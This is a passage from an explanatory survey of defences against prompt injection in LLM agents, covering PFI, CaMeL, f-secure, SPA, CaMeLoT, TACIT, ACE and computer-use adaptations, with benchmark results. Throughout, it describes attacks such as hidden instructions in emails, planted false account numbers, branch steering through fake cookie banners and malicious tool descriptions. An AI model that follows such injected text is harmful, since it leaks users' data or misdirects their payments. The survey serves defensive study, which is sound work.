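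PFI's main addition is a separate check for each of two kinds of data injection. In an *unsafe data flow*, untrusted data ends up in the argument of a privileged tool or in the answer to the user. For example, a user asks the agent to email a news summary to Alice, and the summary contains a phishing link. In an *unsafe control flow*, the agent treats untrusted data as instructions because the user's request leads it to, as with the fake installation guide described earlier.

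Before each tool call, a component called DataGuard checks whether any argument contains a name like `#DATA0`. If one does, and the untrusted agent would not have permission to make the same call, DataGuard asks the user to approve the call. It also asks for approval before the agent includes untrusted data in its final answer. In the invoice example, the payment would trigger an alert showing the account number, the email it came from and the tool about to use it. An attentive user could compare the number with the one on an earlier invoice.

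CtrlGuard handles unsafe control flows. When the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in a document, it requests an answer of a special type, "prompt", from the untrusted agent. CtrlGuard shows the user the text and asks whether they fully trust it. If they do, the full text enters the trusted agent's history. This allows data-dependent tasks that no short answer could support, but the user's approval is the only protection against malicious instructions in that text.

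Across the models Kim and colleagues tested on a modified AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed the task while resisting attack 28% of the time, and PFI did so 56% of the time. No attack succeeded against PFI, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, reasoning that the user might refuse. The security result therefore depends on careful users, and Willison had warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call.

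The paper also reports that PFI raised no false alerts, but it counts any alert as correct if untrusted data reaches a privileged tool or the final answer. An alert about a harmless news summary therefore counts as correct, although the user may find it as annoying as a false one.

Most of PFI's failures came from models mishandling the references. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI did not. The trusted agent misused a data name in 55% of them and asked the untrusted agent a poor question in another 21%. Hiding data also made it harder to recover from errors. When the untrusted agent could not answer a question about a shell task, the trusted agent could not see why and kept trying new commands. Kim and colleagues suggest allowing a fixed set of error messages through. Girrens and Wang's SPA similarly instructs its quarantined model to return an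 explicit failure value if the required format has one.

### Wrong answers from the quarantined model

The quarantined model can still return a false answer. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's original pattern. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the document to whatever address it returns. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The planner then makes the calls the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

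Summaries have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. Another example is an AgentDojo attack designed to make the agent praise a particular travel destination. FIDES does not block this attack because the attack changes neither the tool calls nor who can read private data. The agent's output keeps its untrusted label, so the program can mark it as untrusted when showing it to the user. A stricter policy could block all untrusted text, but it would also block many legitimate summaries.

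Security also depends on what information the planner puts in each query. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the worst case, in which the attacker decides how the quarantined model's answer depends on the query's contents. If the planner includes a private file and a stranger's email in the same query, an instruction in the email can make the model put the file's secrets into its answer. When the planner later sends that answer outside, the secrets leak without any extra tool call.

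Dongol used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a two-model agent without labels leaks secrets that the same plan would not reveal if its model ignored injected instructions. Adding labels to the values and checking them before each call prevented the leak, as long as the attacker could not see which calls the agent had requested. But in Dongol's example, the check also blocked the legitimate reply.

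## Writing the plan as a program before any data is read

A planner that sees only variable names still chooses its tool calls one at a time, and any information it receives between calls can affect the next choice, as the message counts did in the Slack task. The planner can instead write the whole plan as a program before the agent fetches anything. Ordinary software then runs the program, and tool results never go back to the planner.

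The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI.

### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, in which each tool is a function.
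2. An interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree, with a node for each statement and expression, and works through the nodes.
3. When the program needs information from free text, it calls the quarantined model as a function. The call contains a question, the text and the required type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores each result in a variable and tags it with its sources and permitted readers. It also records which earlier variables the result depends on.
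5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool and makes the call only if the policy allows it.

The researchers chose Python because language models already write it well. They needed their own interpreter because standard Python doesn't record which values went into a result. The interpreter accepts only part of the language. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives arbitrary `while` loops as an example of a feature the interpreter doesn't support.

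This division of work can also protect privacy. Extracting an address from an email takes a less capable model than planning does, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then see the user's request but not the emails.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*, a term from software security, where it means that a program can follow only the paths a policy permits. The paper defines a *control-flow plan* as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

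The plan can contain branches, and untrusted data can decide which one the program takes. In the earlier calendar task, the FIDES planner had to inspect the quarantined model's answer before choosing its next call. A CaMeL planner can write both outcomes in advance:

```
wanted = query_ai_assistant("Does this ask for a meeting?", email, bool)
if wanted:
    details = query_ai_assistant("Find the date and time", email, Event)
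    set_event(details)
```

The interpreter reads the value of `wanted`, but the planner never does. As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, an attacker can only choose between the two outcomes. The interpreter also applies the tags on `wanted` to the calls inside the branch, because making those calls reveals something about its value. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that secrets can still leak through branches the program does not take and through repeated runs.

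### The invoice as a program

CaMeL uses the word *capabilities* for the tags that describe a value. *Sources* lists where the value came from, and *Readers* lists who may see it. The name can be confusing, because in most security research a capability is an object that gives its holder access to something, such as a file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that older sense.

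For the request to pay Acme's invoice and post a summary to the manager, the planner might write:

```
1. email   = get_latest_email(sender="Acme")
2. account = query_ai_assistant("Find the account number", email, str)
3. amount  = query_ai_assistant("Find the amount due", email, float)
4. receipt = send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
5. summary = query_ai_assistant("Summarise this invoice", email, str)
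6. send_message(recipient="manager", message=summary)
```

As before, suppose only the user and Acme may read the email, and that the bank's receipt is for the user alone. The interpreter would then hold these records (the table leaves out the wording of the questions, which is trusted):

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `"Acme"` | User's request | Anyone |
| 1 | `email` | Mail tool, with text from the sender | User and Acme |
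| 2 | `account` | Quarantined model, `email` | User and Acme |
| 3 | `amount` | Quarantined model, `email` | User and Acme |
| 4 | `receipt` | Payment tool, `account`, `amount` | User |
| 5 | `summary` | Quarantined model, `email` | User and Acme |
| 6 | `"manager"` | User's request | Anyone |

Even without any policies, the fixed plan stops the first attack, the instruction in white type to forward a contract. The planner finished its work before the email arrived, and no line of the program opens or forwards a contract. The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction when lines 2, 3 and 5 of the program run, but it has no tools.

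Writing the plan first does not help against the second attack, the false account number, because the program runs exactly as written and pays the attacker. The same happens if a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return the wrong number on line 2.

Only a policy on the payment tool's arguments stops both versions. CaMeL's policies are Python functions that examine a call, its arguments and their capabilities, and then allow or deny the call with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues show one that accepts a new password only if it comes from a trusted source. A payment policy could have the same form:

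```
def check_send_money(args):
    if is_trusted(args["recipient"]):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The account number does not come from the user.")
```

On line 4, the interpreter traces `account` back to `email` and refuses the call, whether or not the number is Acme's. A more practical policy could accept accounts among the user's saved payees and ask the user about any others, as Willison suggests for email addresses.

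On line 6, a policy that checks readers blocks the post, again because the manager isn't allowed to read the email. Such a policy can be useful even when the recipient is untrusted, as in the earlier example of the document for Bob. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that CaMeL can refuse to share a confidential document with an unauthorised person even if the quarantined model supplied the address. The same policy could allow the email if the address belonged to someone who could already read the document.

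Capabilities can also differ between parts of a single result. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the permitted readers of a calendar event are the user and the people invited. The event's description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. That information is usually available only when the tool returns the event, so the interpreter has to label the description as trusted or untrusted while the program is running.

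Girrens and Wang note that policies like these can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot. But because each tool has its own policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. If a developer writes careful rules for email but forgets that calendar invitations also send text to other people, an attacker can use the invitations. The rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. In Garby and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on the policies halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

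### Fixing a list of calls, or one step at a time

A plan can be simpler than a program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called *plan-then-execute*, in which the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. It may then read the results as they arrive and use them to fill in missing arguments, but it cannot change the list.

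In their example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email John's address, and it leaves the body to be filled in later. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the address, but it can change what the body says.

CaMeL uses a pattern called *code-then-execute*. When asked to email John a calendar schedule, the agent writes a short program that reads the calendar, passes the result to a separate model for formatting, and emails him the formatted text. Instructions injected into a calendar entry can still change the body of the email.

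The program specifies where each argument comes from. Under plan-then-execute, by contrast, one model may have read several tool results before it fills in an argument, so the text it writes could draw on any of them. If the agent had also opened a private file, an injected instruction could make the model copy the file's contents into the email. In the program, the email body can contain only what the formatting model produces from the calendar. The interpreter can also attach the calendar's sources and readers to that text, so that a policy can check them.

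Neither pattern protects against malicious text in the request itself. If a user copies a paragraph from an attacker's website into the request, the planner reads it as part of the request and may write the attacker's steps into the plan.

An earlier system, f-secure, fixes the plan one step at a time. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, split the agent into a planner, an executor that follows fixed rules, and a security monitor. Each step has five fields: its number, an instruction in words, the tool or model to use, the input, and the expected output. The input can refer to an earlier result by a name such as `{Data_output: 2}`. The system repeats this cycle:

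1. The planner writes the next step. It can see the request, the earlier steps and those results that the monitor considers trusted.
2. The monitor checks the step's format and asks for a new one if it finds an error.
3. The executor replaces each reference with the stored data, which may be untrusted, and runs the step.
4. The monitor labels the output with the join of the labels of the inputs. It stores the output and gives the planner a reference to it.

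The monitor checks each item in a result separately. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the user wants to notify a manager if any emailed budget exceeds $1,000. The agent finds two emails from coworkers and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner the coworkers' emails and hides the attacker's, so the planner can base its next step on the real figures. CaMeL's planner never reads tool results, even trusted ones, so it would have to write the comparison into the program beforehand.

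Wu and colleagues prove a property they call *execution trace non-compromise*. Let π be a sequence of steps, q the user's request, and Q₁ and Q₂ two versions of the information available to the system. If the two versions contain the same trusted information, then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

The formula means that an attacker who rewrites all the untrusted data cannot make any sequence of steps more or less likely. It uses probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

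The theorem covers the steps but not the values they use. Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call. In the invoice example, the planner could write a payment step whose input is `{Data_output: 2}`, and the executor would fill in whatever account number the email contained. The payment would then go to the attacker even though the hidden instruction failed.

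Retries may also weaken the guarantee. When a step fails, f-secure's planner writes a new one. An attacker who can supply a file that makes a step fail may therefore affect what the agent does next. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability, and this exclusion probably covers this case.

### Unexpected results and steps found in the data

The main drawback of planning ahead is that the program can handle only situations the planner anticipated. Acme's email might contain a link to the invoice instead of the invoice, or list two unpaid bills. An ordinary agent would change its approach after reading the email, but a fixed program fails unless it has a branch for the situation.

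Letting the planner revise the program after a failure would restore some flexibility, but the revision would depend on what happened during the run. Girrens and Wang's SPA therefore calls its planner only once per request. It does not return tool results to the planner, or even why a check rejected the plan. They argue that with repeated feedback, the planner could keep altering an unsafe plan until it passed the checks.

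CaMeL checks each policy when the program reaches the relevant call, so a refusal can leave a task partly finished. If the user approved the payment on line 4 but the policy refused the message on line 6, the payment would already have gone through. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. If the planner omits the approval request, the agent may complete a long investigation before the final step fails. The refusal is predictable, but CaMeL cannot use it to improve the plan before the program starts.

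Some tasks cannot be planned before any data is read. If the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of strict isolation, and they use "data-dependent" only for tasks like this one. Costa and colleagues define the term more broadly, so it also covers the calendar task, which a program with branches can handle. FIDES could attempt the to-do list, but only by letting the email into the planner's context.

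### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Planning ahead seems least suited to *computer-use agents*, which operate a mouse and keyboard and normally look at a screenshot after every action. Their tool calls are also less informative than calls to an email tool, because the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at that position.

Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to this setting. The planner writes the entire program without seeing the screen. A quarantined model that can read images looks at the screenshots and answers the program's questions. The program follows a pattern they call Observe-Verify-Act, as in this simplified example:

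```
seen = summarize_screenshot("Look for a cookie banner")
if verify_hypothesis(seen, "A cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("the button that closes the cookie banner"))
```

The first line collects a description of the screen. The second has a model compare the description with a situation the planner predicted, and the third acts only if they match. The planner's standing instructions include routines for common situations, such as cookie banners and failed clicks, so it does not have to write new ones for each task.

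These programs are much longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report these averages:

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, generic instructions | Screen tasks, Observe-Verify-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of each screen program is fallback code that does not run on a given attempt, but the extra branches help the agent solve more tasks. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the agent solved 11 with generic instructions and 35 with Observe-Verify-Act, given three attempts per task.

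The paper's main result is that the isolated agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The agent reached that figure by solving 62 of 109 tasks associated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in at least one of five attempts. It solved only 31 on a single attempt. A user would need some way to tell which of the five attempts had worked, and failed attempts on a real computer can have lasting effects.

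Foerster and colleagues also built a version in the style of FIDES, which writes one line of the program at a time. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

Both versions omit the policies on tool arguments, because a click's coordinates alone are not enough to decide whether to allow it. This leaves the agent open to an attack the paper calls *branch steering*. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The program uses the quarantined model to find the cookie banner, but gets the position of the advertisement and clicks on it. Although every action is in the plan, the click leads to the attacker's site. The attack works partly because cookie handling is predictable enough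 for the attacker to prepare for it without knowing the rest of the program.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake banner in simple image advertisements but missed it in advertisements that contained their own code. The second used another model to check the first model's answer. It had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and small, deliberate changes to an advertisement's pixels also defeated it.

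Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, instead let the planner see the trusted parts of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, first masks web pages and documents, then uses fixed rules to uncover elements that only the site's operator can change, such as menu labels. Forum posts and emails stay hidden. Screen locations now have trust labels, so a policy can check clicks, and SA-CUA blocks clicking and typing in untrusted areas.

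The planner sometimes needs a value from a hidden area. In one example, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. Before SA-CUA reveals the name, a component that has not seen it works out the expected answer from trusted sources, which can include the planner model's own knowledge. Ordinary code then checks whether the hidden name matches the expected answer. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot get an arbitrary name accepted.

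On a version of the RedTeamCUA benchmark, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks and the CaMeL-based agent completed 18.5%, both using Qwen3.8-27B. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA, but its threat model assumes that the user has listed the trusted websites and email contacts in advance and that nobody has broken into those sites. The choice of model may have widened the gap in task completion. Foerster and colleagues found that their agent's success depended mainly on the quality of the planner, and a 27-billion-parameter model is small for writing 200-line programs without seeing the screen.

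## Checking a plan's data flows before it runs

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it can pay an invoice and then block the call that posts the summary. But the whole program exists before the first tool runs, so ordinary code can trace the data through it and reject the program in advance. Programmers call this *static* checking, as opposed to *dynamic* checking at run time. In 1977, Dorothy and Peter Denning described static checks on information flow in ordinary programs.

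A static checker rejects an unsafe plan before the agent sends any money or messages. But it runs before the contents of emails are available, so it cannot determine which branch of the plan will run and must assume that either might. Suppose a plan pays invoices under $100 and shows larger ones to the user, and the policy forbids paying an account number taken from an email. A run-time check would block only the payments, while a static checker rejects the whole plan, so the user does not see the larger invoices either.

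The checker also has to label data before it arrives. A run-time system can label a colleague's email as trusted and a stranger's as untrusted, but a static checker has to treat both as untrusted if the same mail tool may return either.

### SPA's plan language

Girrens and Wang's SPA makes its plans easy to check by restricting what they can contain. The planner writes a list of steps in JSON, a common text format for structured data. There are six kinds of step:

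| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a value stored during an earlier request |
| `tool` | Calls a tool; no other step can act on the outside world |
| `q-llm` | Has the quarantined model turn its input into a value of a declared format |
| `display` | Shows values to the user |
| `condition` | Runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

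The inputs to a step can be fixed values, earlier variables, fields of those variables, or lists and objects built from them. The language has no arithmetic, no text templates and no functions written by the planner, so a plan has to use a tool or the quarantined model to add two invoices. A condition can make one comparison, such as "equals" or "less than", or test whether a value exists. It cannot combine tests with "and" or "or", so the planner has to nest conditions.

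With these limits, the variable names in a step show all the earlier data it uses. Variables created inside a branch or loop also disappear when that branch or loop ends. The checker can therefore go through the plan once, in order. In an ordinary program, one pass through a loop can change the data that the next pass uses, so a checker may have to analyse the loop repeatedly.

SPA calls the planner once. It then checks the plan's form, checks its data flows, and passes it to an interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps. A failure at any stage ends the request.

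### How the checker computes labels

The checker keeps a label for every variable and a *program-counter label*, written pc, for everything that influenced whether the plan reaches the current step. At the start, pc is the label of the user's request. Girrens and Wang define the label of a step *s* that uses the variables x₁, …, xₙ as

λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

The step is therefore as restricted as pc and all its inputs together. Data may then flow from a source to a destination only if

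C(source) ⊑ C(destination) and I(destination) ⊑ I(source).

C is confidentiality and I is integrity. The destination must be cleared for data as secret as the source's, and the source must be at least as trusted as the destination requires.

Each tool has an input policy, which sets the most secret and the least trusted data it may receive. Each tool also has an output label λ_out, and the checker labels the tool's result λ_eff(s) ⊔ λ_out. The output label accounts for properties of the result that can't be inferred from the arguments. For example, a web search returns text written by strangers even when the query came from the user. The quarantined model has no input policy because it cannot take actions, and its answer keeps the label λ_eff(s).

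For a condition with test *p*, the checker uses the label pc ⊔ λ(p) in both branches. In the calendar task, the test depends on an untrusted answer about whether an email asks for a meeting. Creating the event therefore counts as an untrusted action, even if the user supplied the date and the guests. For a loop, the checker does the same with the collection's label in place of the test's.

The checker treats `display` steps less strictly. If the user is not allowed to see a value, or the value is not trusted enough to display, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker and lets the rest of the plan run.

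### The invoice plan, line by line

The CaMeL program for the Acme invoice translates directly into `tool` and `q-llm` steps. Suppose the deployer uses two confidentiality levels, public and private, and two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted. The request is public and trusted. The payment and message tools may receive private data but require trusted input.

| Line | Label of the step | Check | Label of the result |
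|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch Acme's email | public, trusted | passes | private, untrusted |
| 2. Find the account number | private, untrusted | none needed | private, untrusted |
| 3. Find the amount due | private, untrusted | none needed | private, untrusted |
| 4. Pay the invoice | private, untrusted | fails | (none) |

The checker stops at line 4, and the request ends without SPA even fetching the email.

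If the user had typed the account number and the amount, both would have the request's label, and the payment would pass. The checker would then reach the post to the manager. The user named the manager, but the text of the summary comes from the email, so the whole call is untrusted and would fail. SPA would reject the entire plan, including the payment, which was acceptable by itself.

The deployer could set the message tool to accept untrusted input, but this would also allow a recipient's address taken from a stranger's email, because SPA applies a single integrity requirement to all of a tool's arguments. Similarly, the confidentiality limit cannot allow a private summary to go to the manager but not to an outsider. SPA's labels are fairly fine-grained, with one for each variable, but its policy treats each call as a unit. FIDES, by contrast, can require a trusted recipient and still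 accept untrusted text.

### What SPA's checks cost

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with the small model gpt-5.4-nano as both planner and quarantined model. They ran everything with and without the flow checks:

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without flow checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| With flow checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

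The checks rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Some of these rejections occur because SPA sets only one requirement per tool. SPA also has no form of endorsement. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument and adding limited endorsement, but they have not measured how many tasks each change would recover.

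Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. In those four, all on one banking task, planted text misled the quarantined model, and its answer reached tools that should have required trusted input. Three led to unauthorised transfers and one to an unauthorised password change. The flow checks blocked all four but reduced utility by 24 percentage points. Their benefit would look larger on a benchmark with many invoices containing false account numbers.

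Utility fell by 35 points in Travel, 29 in Slack and 25 in Workspace, but only 6 in Banking. The drop in Banking may be small partly because of how AgentDojo scores tasks. Girrens and Wang found five banking tasks that it marks as complete even when the agent has done nothing, so rejecting the plans for those tasks would not lower the score.

### Checking the order of calls with CaMeLoT

SPA's rules apply to one flow at a time. A security team might also want rules about order, for example that an agent must close every incident ticket it opens. Checking the labels on each call cannot enforce this rule, because the violation is a call that never happens. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check CaMeL's plans against rules of this kind before CaMeL runs them:

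1. CaMeLoT parses the plan into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It labels each variable by its source. Derived values get the label of their least trusted input.
3. It turns the plan into a *finite-state machine*, a map of the points in the plan and the possible moves between them. After each pass through a loop, for example, the plan may either repeat the loop or leave it.
4. An existing program called nuXmv checks the map against the rules. Programs of this kind are called *model checkers*.
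5. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner and asks for a new plan, up to a set number of times.

Developers write the rules in *computation tree logic* (CTL), which can describe all the possible futures of a plan. A is short for "on every path", G for "always" and F for "eventually". Two of the rules are

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

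AG(call_create_incident_ticket ⇒ AF(call_resolve_incident ∨ call_escalate_to_ir_team)).

The first policy forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source, and would reject the invoice plan. Unlike SPA's policy, it specifies individual arguments, so a similar rule for messages could check the recipient alone. The second requires the agent to eventually resolve every ticket it opens or pass it to the incident response team.

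A passing result proves something about the map, and it applies to the plan only if the map includes everything the plan can do. The map ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it also contains paths the plan could never take. If a rule must hold on every path, these extra paths can make a safe plan fail the check but should not hide a dangerous path. However, an impossible path could wrongly satisfy a rule that requires only that some path exists. CaMeLoT uses some rules of this kind to check whether a plan can still complete the user's task.

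CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file. CaMeLoT also leaves checks on private data to CaMeL, which still checks every call as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on all 97 user tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan did not complete the task under either system. The systems reached the same decision on 59 of the other 75. CaMeLoT alone allowed the plan in 9 tasks, and CaMeL alone allowed it in 7.

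Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a safe plan for a security analyst's agent and seven unsafe variants, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved tainted data. They expected this result because they chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The test is evidence that the logic can express these rules, but it doesn't measure how common such unsafe plans are.

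One rule is supposed to require human approval before the agent isolates a computer, but its formula checks only that the plan has called `request_ir_approval`, not that anyone approved. The tool itself therefore has to stop the run after a refusal.

This matters for repair because a planner told that its plan failed the check may add the missing call without achieving the rule's purpose. Girrens and Wang avoid this by never giving the planner a second try. CaMeLoT's feedback is safer than feedback from a failed run because no tool has run yet, so it contains no text from emails or web pages. The remaining risk is that the planner finds a gap in the rules.

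### Checking code with a type system: TACIT

TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, uses the compiler of an existing programming language, Scala 3, to do the check. The agent writes Scala code instead of calling tools directly. In TACIT, a capability is an object that grants access, whereas CaMeL's capabilities are tags. An experimental Scala feature called *capture checking* records, in each function's type, which capabilities it can use.

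The program wraps secret data in a container called `Classified`. Code can transform the contents only with a *pure* function, which has no access to any capability. In this simplified example, `f` is a file:

```
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)      // compiles
key.map(text => f.write(text))    // does not compile
```

The first function computes a length, and the result stays inside a `Classified` container. The second tries to write the key to a file, but its type shows that it uses `f`, so the compiler rejects the code before it runs. When the agent prints a classified value, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the contents in a separate output. To summarise a classified document, the agent can send it to a trusted local model, whose answer is also classified.

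This approach tracks what code can do, whereas CaMeL tracks where each value came from. Because the types record the capabilities each function uses, the compiler can check functions one at a time. The agent can therefore define its own functions, including recursive ones, which CaMeL's language does not allow.

In TACIT, the agent works in an ordinary loop rather than fixing a whole plan in advance, and the compiler checks each piece of code before it runs. If the compiler rejects the third piece, the first two have already run.

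Odersky and colleagues tested it on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 requests in which the user tried to get the secrets, some by posing as an administrator. With the secrets wrapped, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed any in 131 trials each. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. With the wrapper, Claude completed 99% of the attacked tasks, up from 83% without it, and MiniMax completed 90%, up from 88%.

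Writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls did not hurt performance much. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on AgentDojo with two of the models from CaMeL's evaluation and recorded one successful attack, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. They describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's, but the individual results differ widely. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% of Workspace tasks and TACIT 53%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1% of Travel tasks and TACIT 64%.

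Computer-checked proofs cover the basic type system, but TACIT also relies on a "safe mode" that bans features such as unchecked type conversions. Researchers have not yet proved that this mode provides the promised guarantees. The type system also does not control outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

`Classified` protects confidentiality, but integrity is harder for TACIT to protect. Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful injection must either send private data somewhere unauthorised or use a capability the agent was not given. The false invoice does neither, because the agent needs the capability to make payments, and paying the wrong account requires no other. To stop it, the payment function would need its own check on where the account number came from.

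### Planning without reading tool descriptions

None of these checks protects the planning step itself, when the planner usually reads tool descriptions that an outsider may have written. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack with two taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. The user asked for the fare between two streets. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out, and the user received only QuickRide's fare. The attack worked against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in a separate environment but trusts the descriptions when planning.

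ACE hides the descriptions of installed apps from the planner. A model invents *abstract apps* using only the user's request, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. For "summarise this file", it might invent a document loader and a text summariser. The planner writes a program using these abstract apps, and ACE then looks for installed apps that can perform the same tasks.

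ACE first filters the installed apps by how closely their descriptions match those of the abstract apps. A second model then judges each remaining pair of abstract and installed apps separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail. For each pair, the model also writes code to convert between the two apps' inputs and outputs. QuickRide can still be chosen because its own description presents it as an excellent fare calculator.

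ACE checks the data flows only after it has chosen installed apps for the plan, because the security labels belong to those apps. In one example from Li and colleagues, a plan loads bank details, labelled "financial", and passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data. ACE rejects that choice of apps. If another choice would pass, ACE can use it, and it prefers choices that need fewer permissions. But the user has to label the data sources, and the check will miss a leak from any source the user forgets to label.

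Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an app returns a malicious instruction. ACE never ran an attacker's app, because by design it never passes an app's output to its own models. ACE found the right app in 82.1% of cases and completed 75.2%.

SPA's optional abstract mode is based on the same idea but performed much worse. About 75% of runs failed because SPA could not match an invented tool to an installed one. On AgentDojo without attacks, the agent completed 14.1% of tasks with the flow checks off and 6.7% with them on. It completed none of the Travel tasks.

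The benchmarks explain part of the difference. An InjecAgent request is built around one user app, while AgentDojo tasks often need several tools, and SPA stops if any of them has no match. If each tool had an independent 82% chance of a match, a plan with four tools would succeed about 45% of the time. SPA's much lower rate suggests that its matching was also worse. SPA's matching used gpt-5.4-nano and considered at most three installed tools for each abstract one, while ACE's best result used GPT-4o and o3-mini.

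In SPA's normal mode, the planner reads the real descriptions, and the flow checks limit the damage a malicious description can do. The deployer sets the labels and policies, so a tool cannot label itself as trusted. But QuickRide's trick would still work, because leaving out a competitor breaks no data-flow rule.

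## Flows through branches and retries, relabelling, and what has been proved

An action can reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose an agent runs these two lines on a customer's account:

```
if account.balance > threshold:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "hello")
```

The address and the message are both public, but a stranger who knows the program and receives the email learns that the balance is above the threshold. This is an *implicit flow*. An *explicit flow* would put the balance, or something computed from it, into the email. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies the same distinction to text that a language model writes. A flow is explicit if fragments of the original text appear in the new text, possibly transformed, and implicit if the original text only controls the agent's decision to write the new text.

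Implicit flows affect integrity too. If the test depended on a web page instead of the balance, whoever wrote the page would decide whether the agent sent the email.

SPA's checker catches these flows in advance with its program-counter label, pc, which covers everything that decided whether the plan reaches the current step. (A program counter is the part of a processor that records which instruction comes next.) A system can also update pc while the program runs, making it secret when the program enters the branch above and restoring its earlier value afterwards. CaMeL tracks branches this way, so it treats the call to `send_email` as secret and blocks it.

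### A line that does not run

A branch can also change a variable and leave the tool call for later. This version has the same effect as the first program:

```
1. tmp  = True
2. rich = True
3. if account.balance > threshold: tmp = False
4. if tmp: rich = False
5. if rich: send_email("stranger@example.com", "hello")
```

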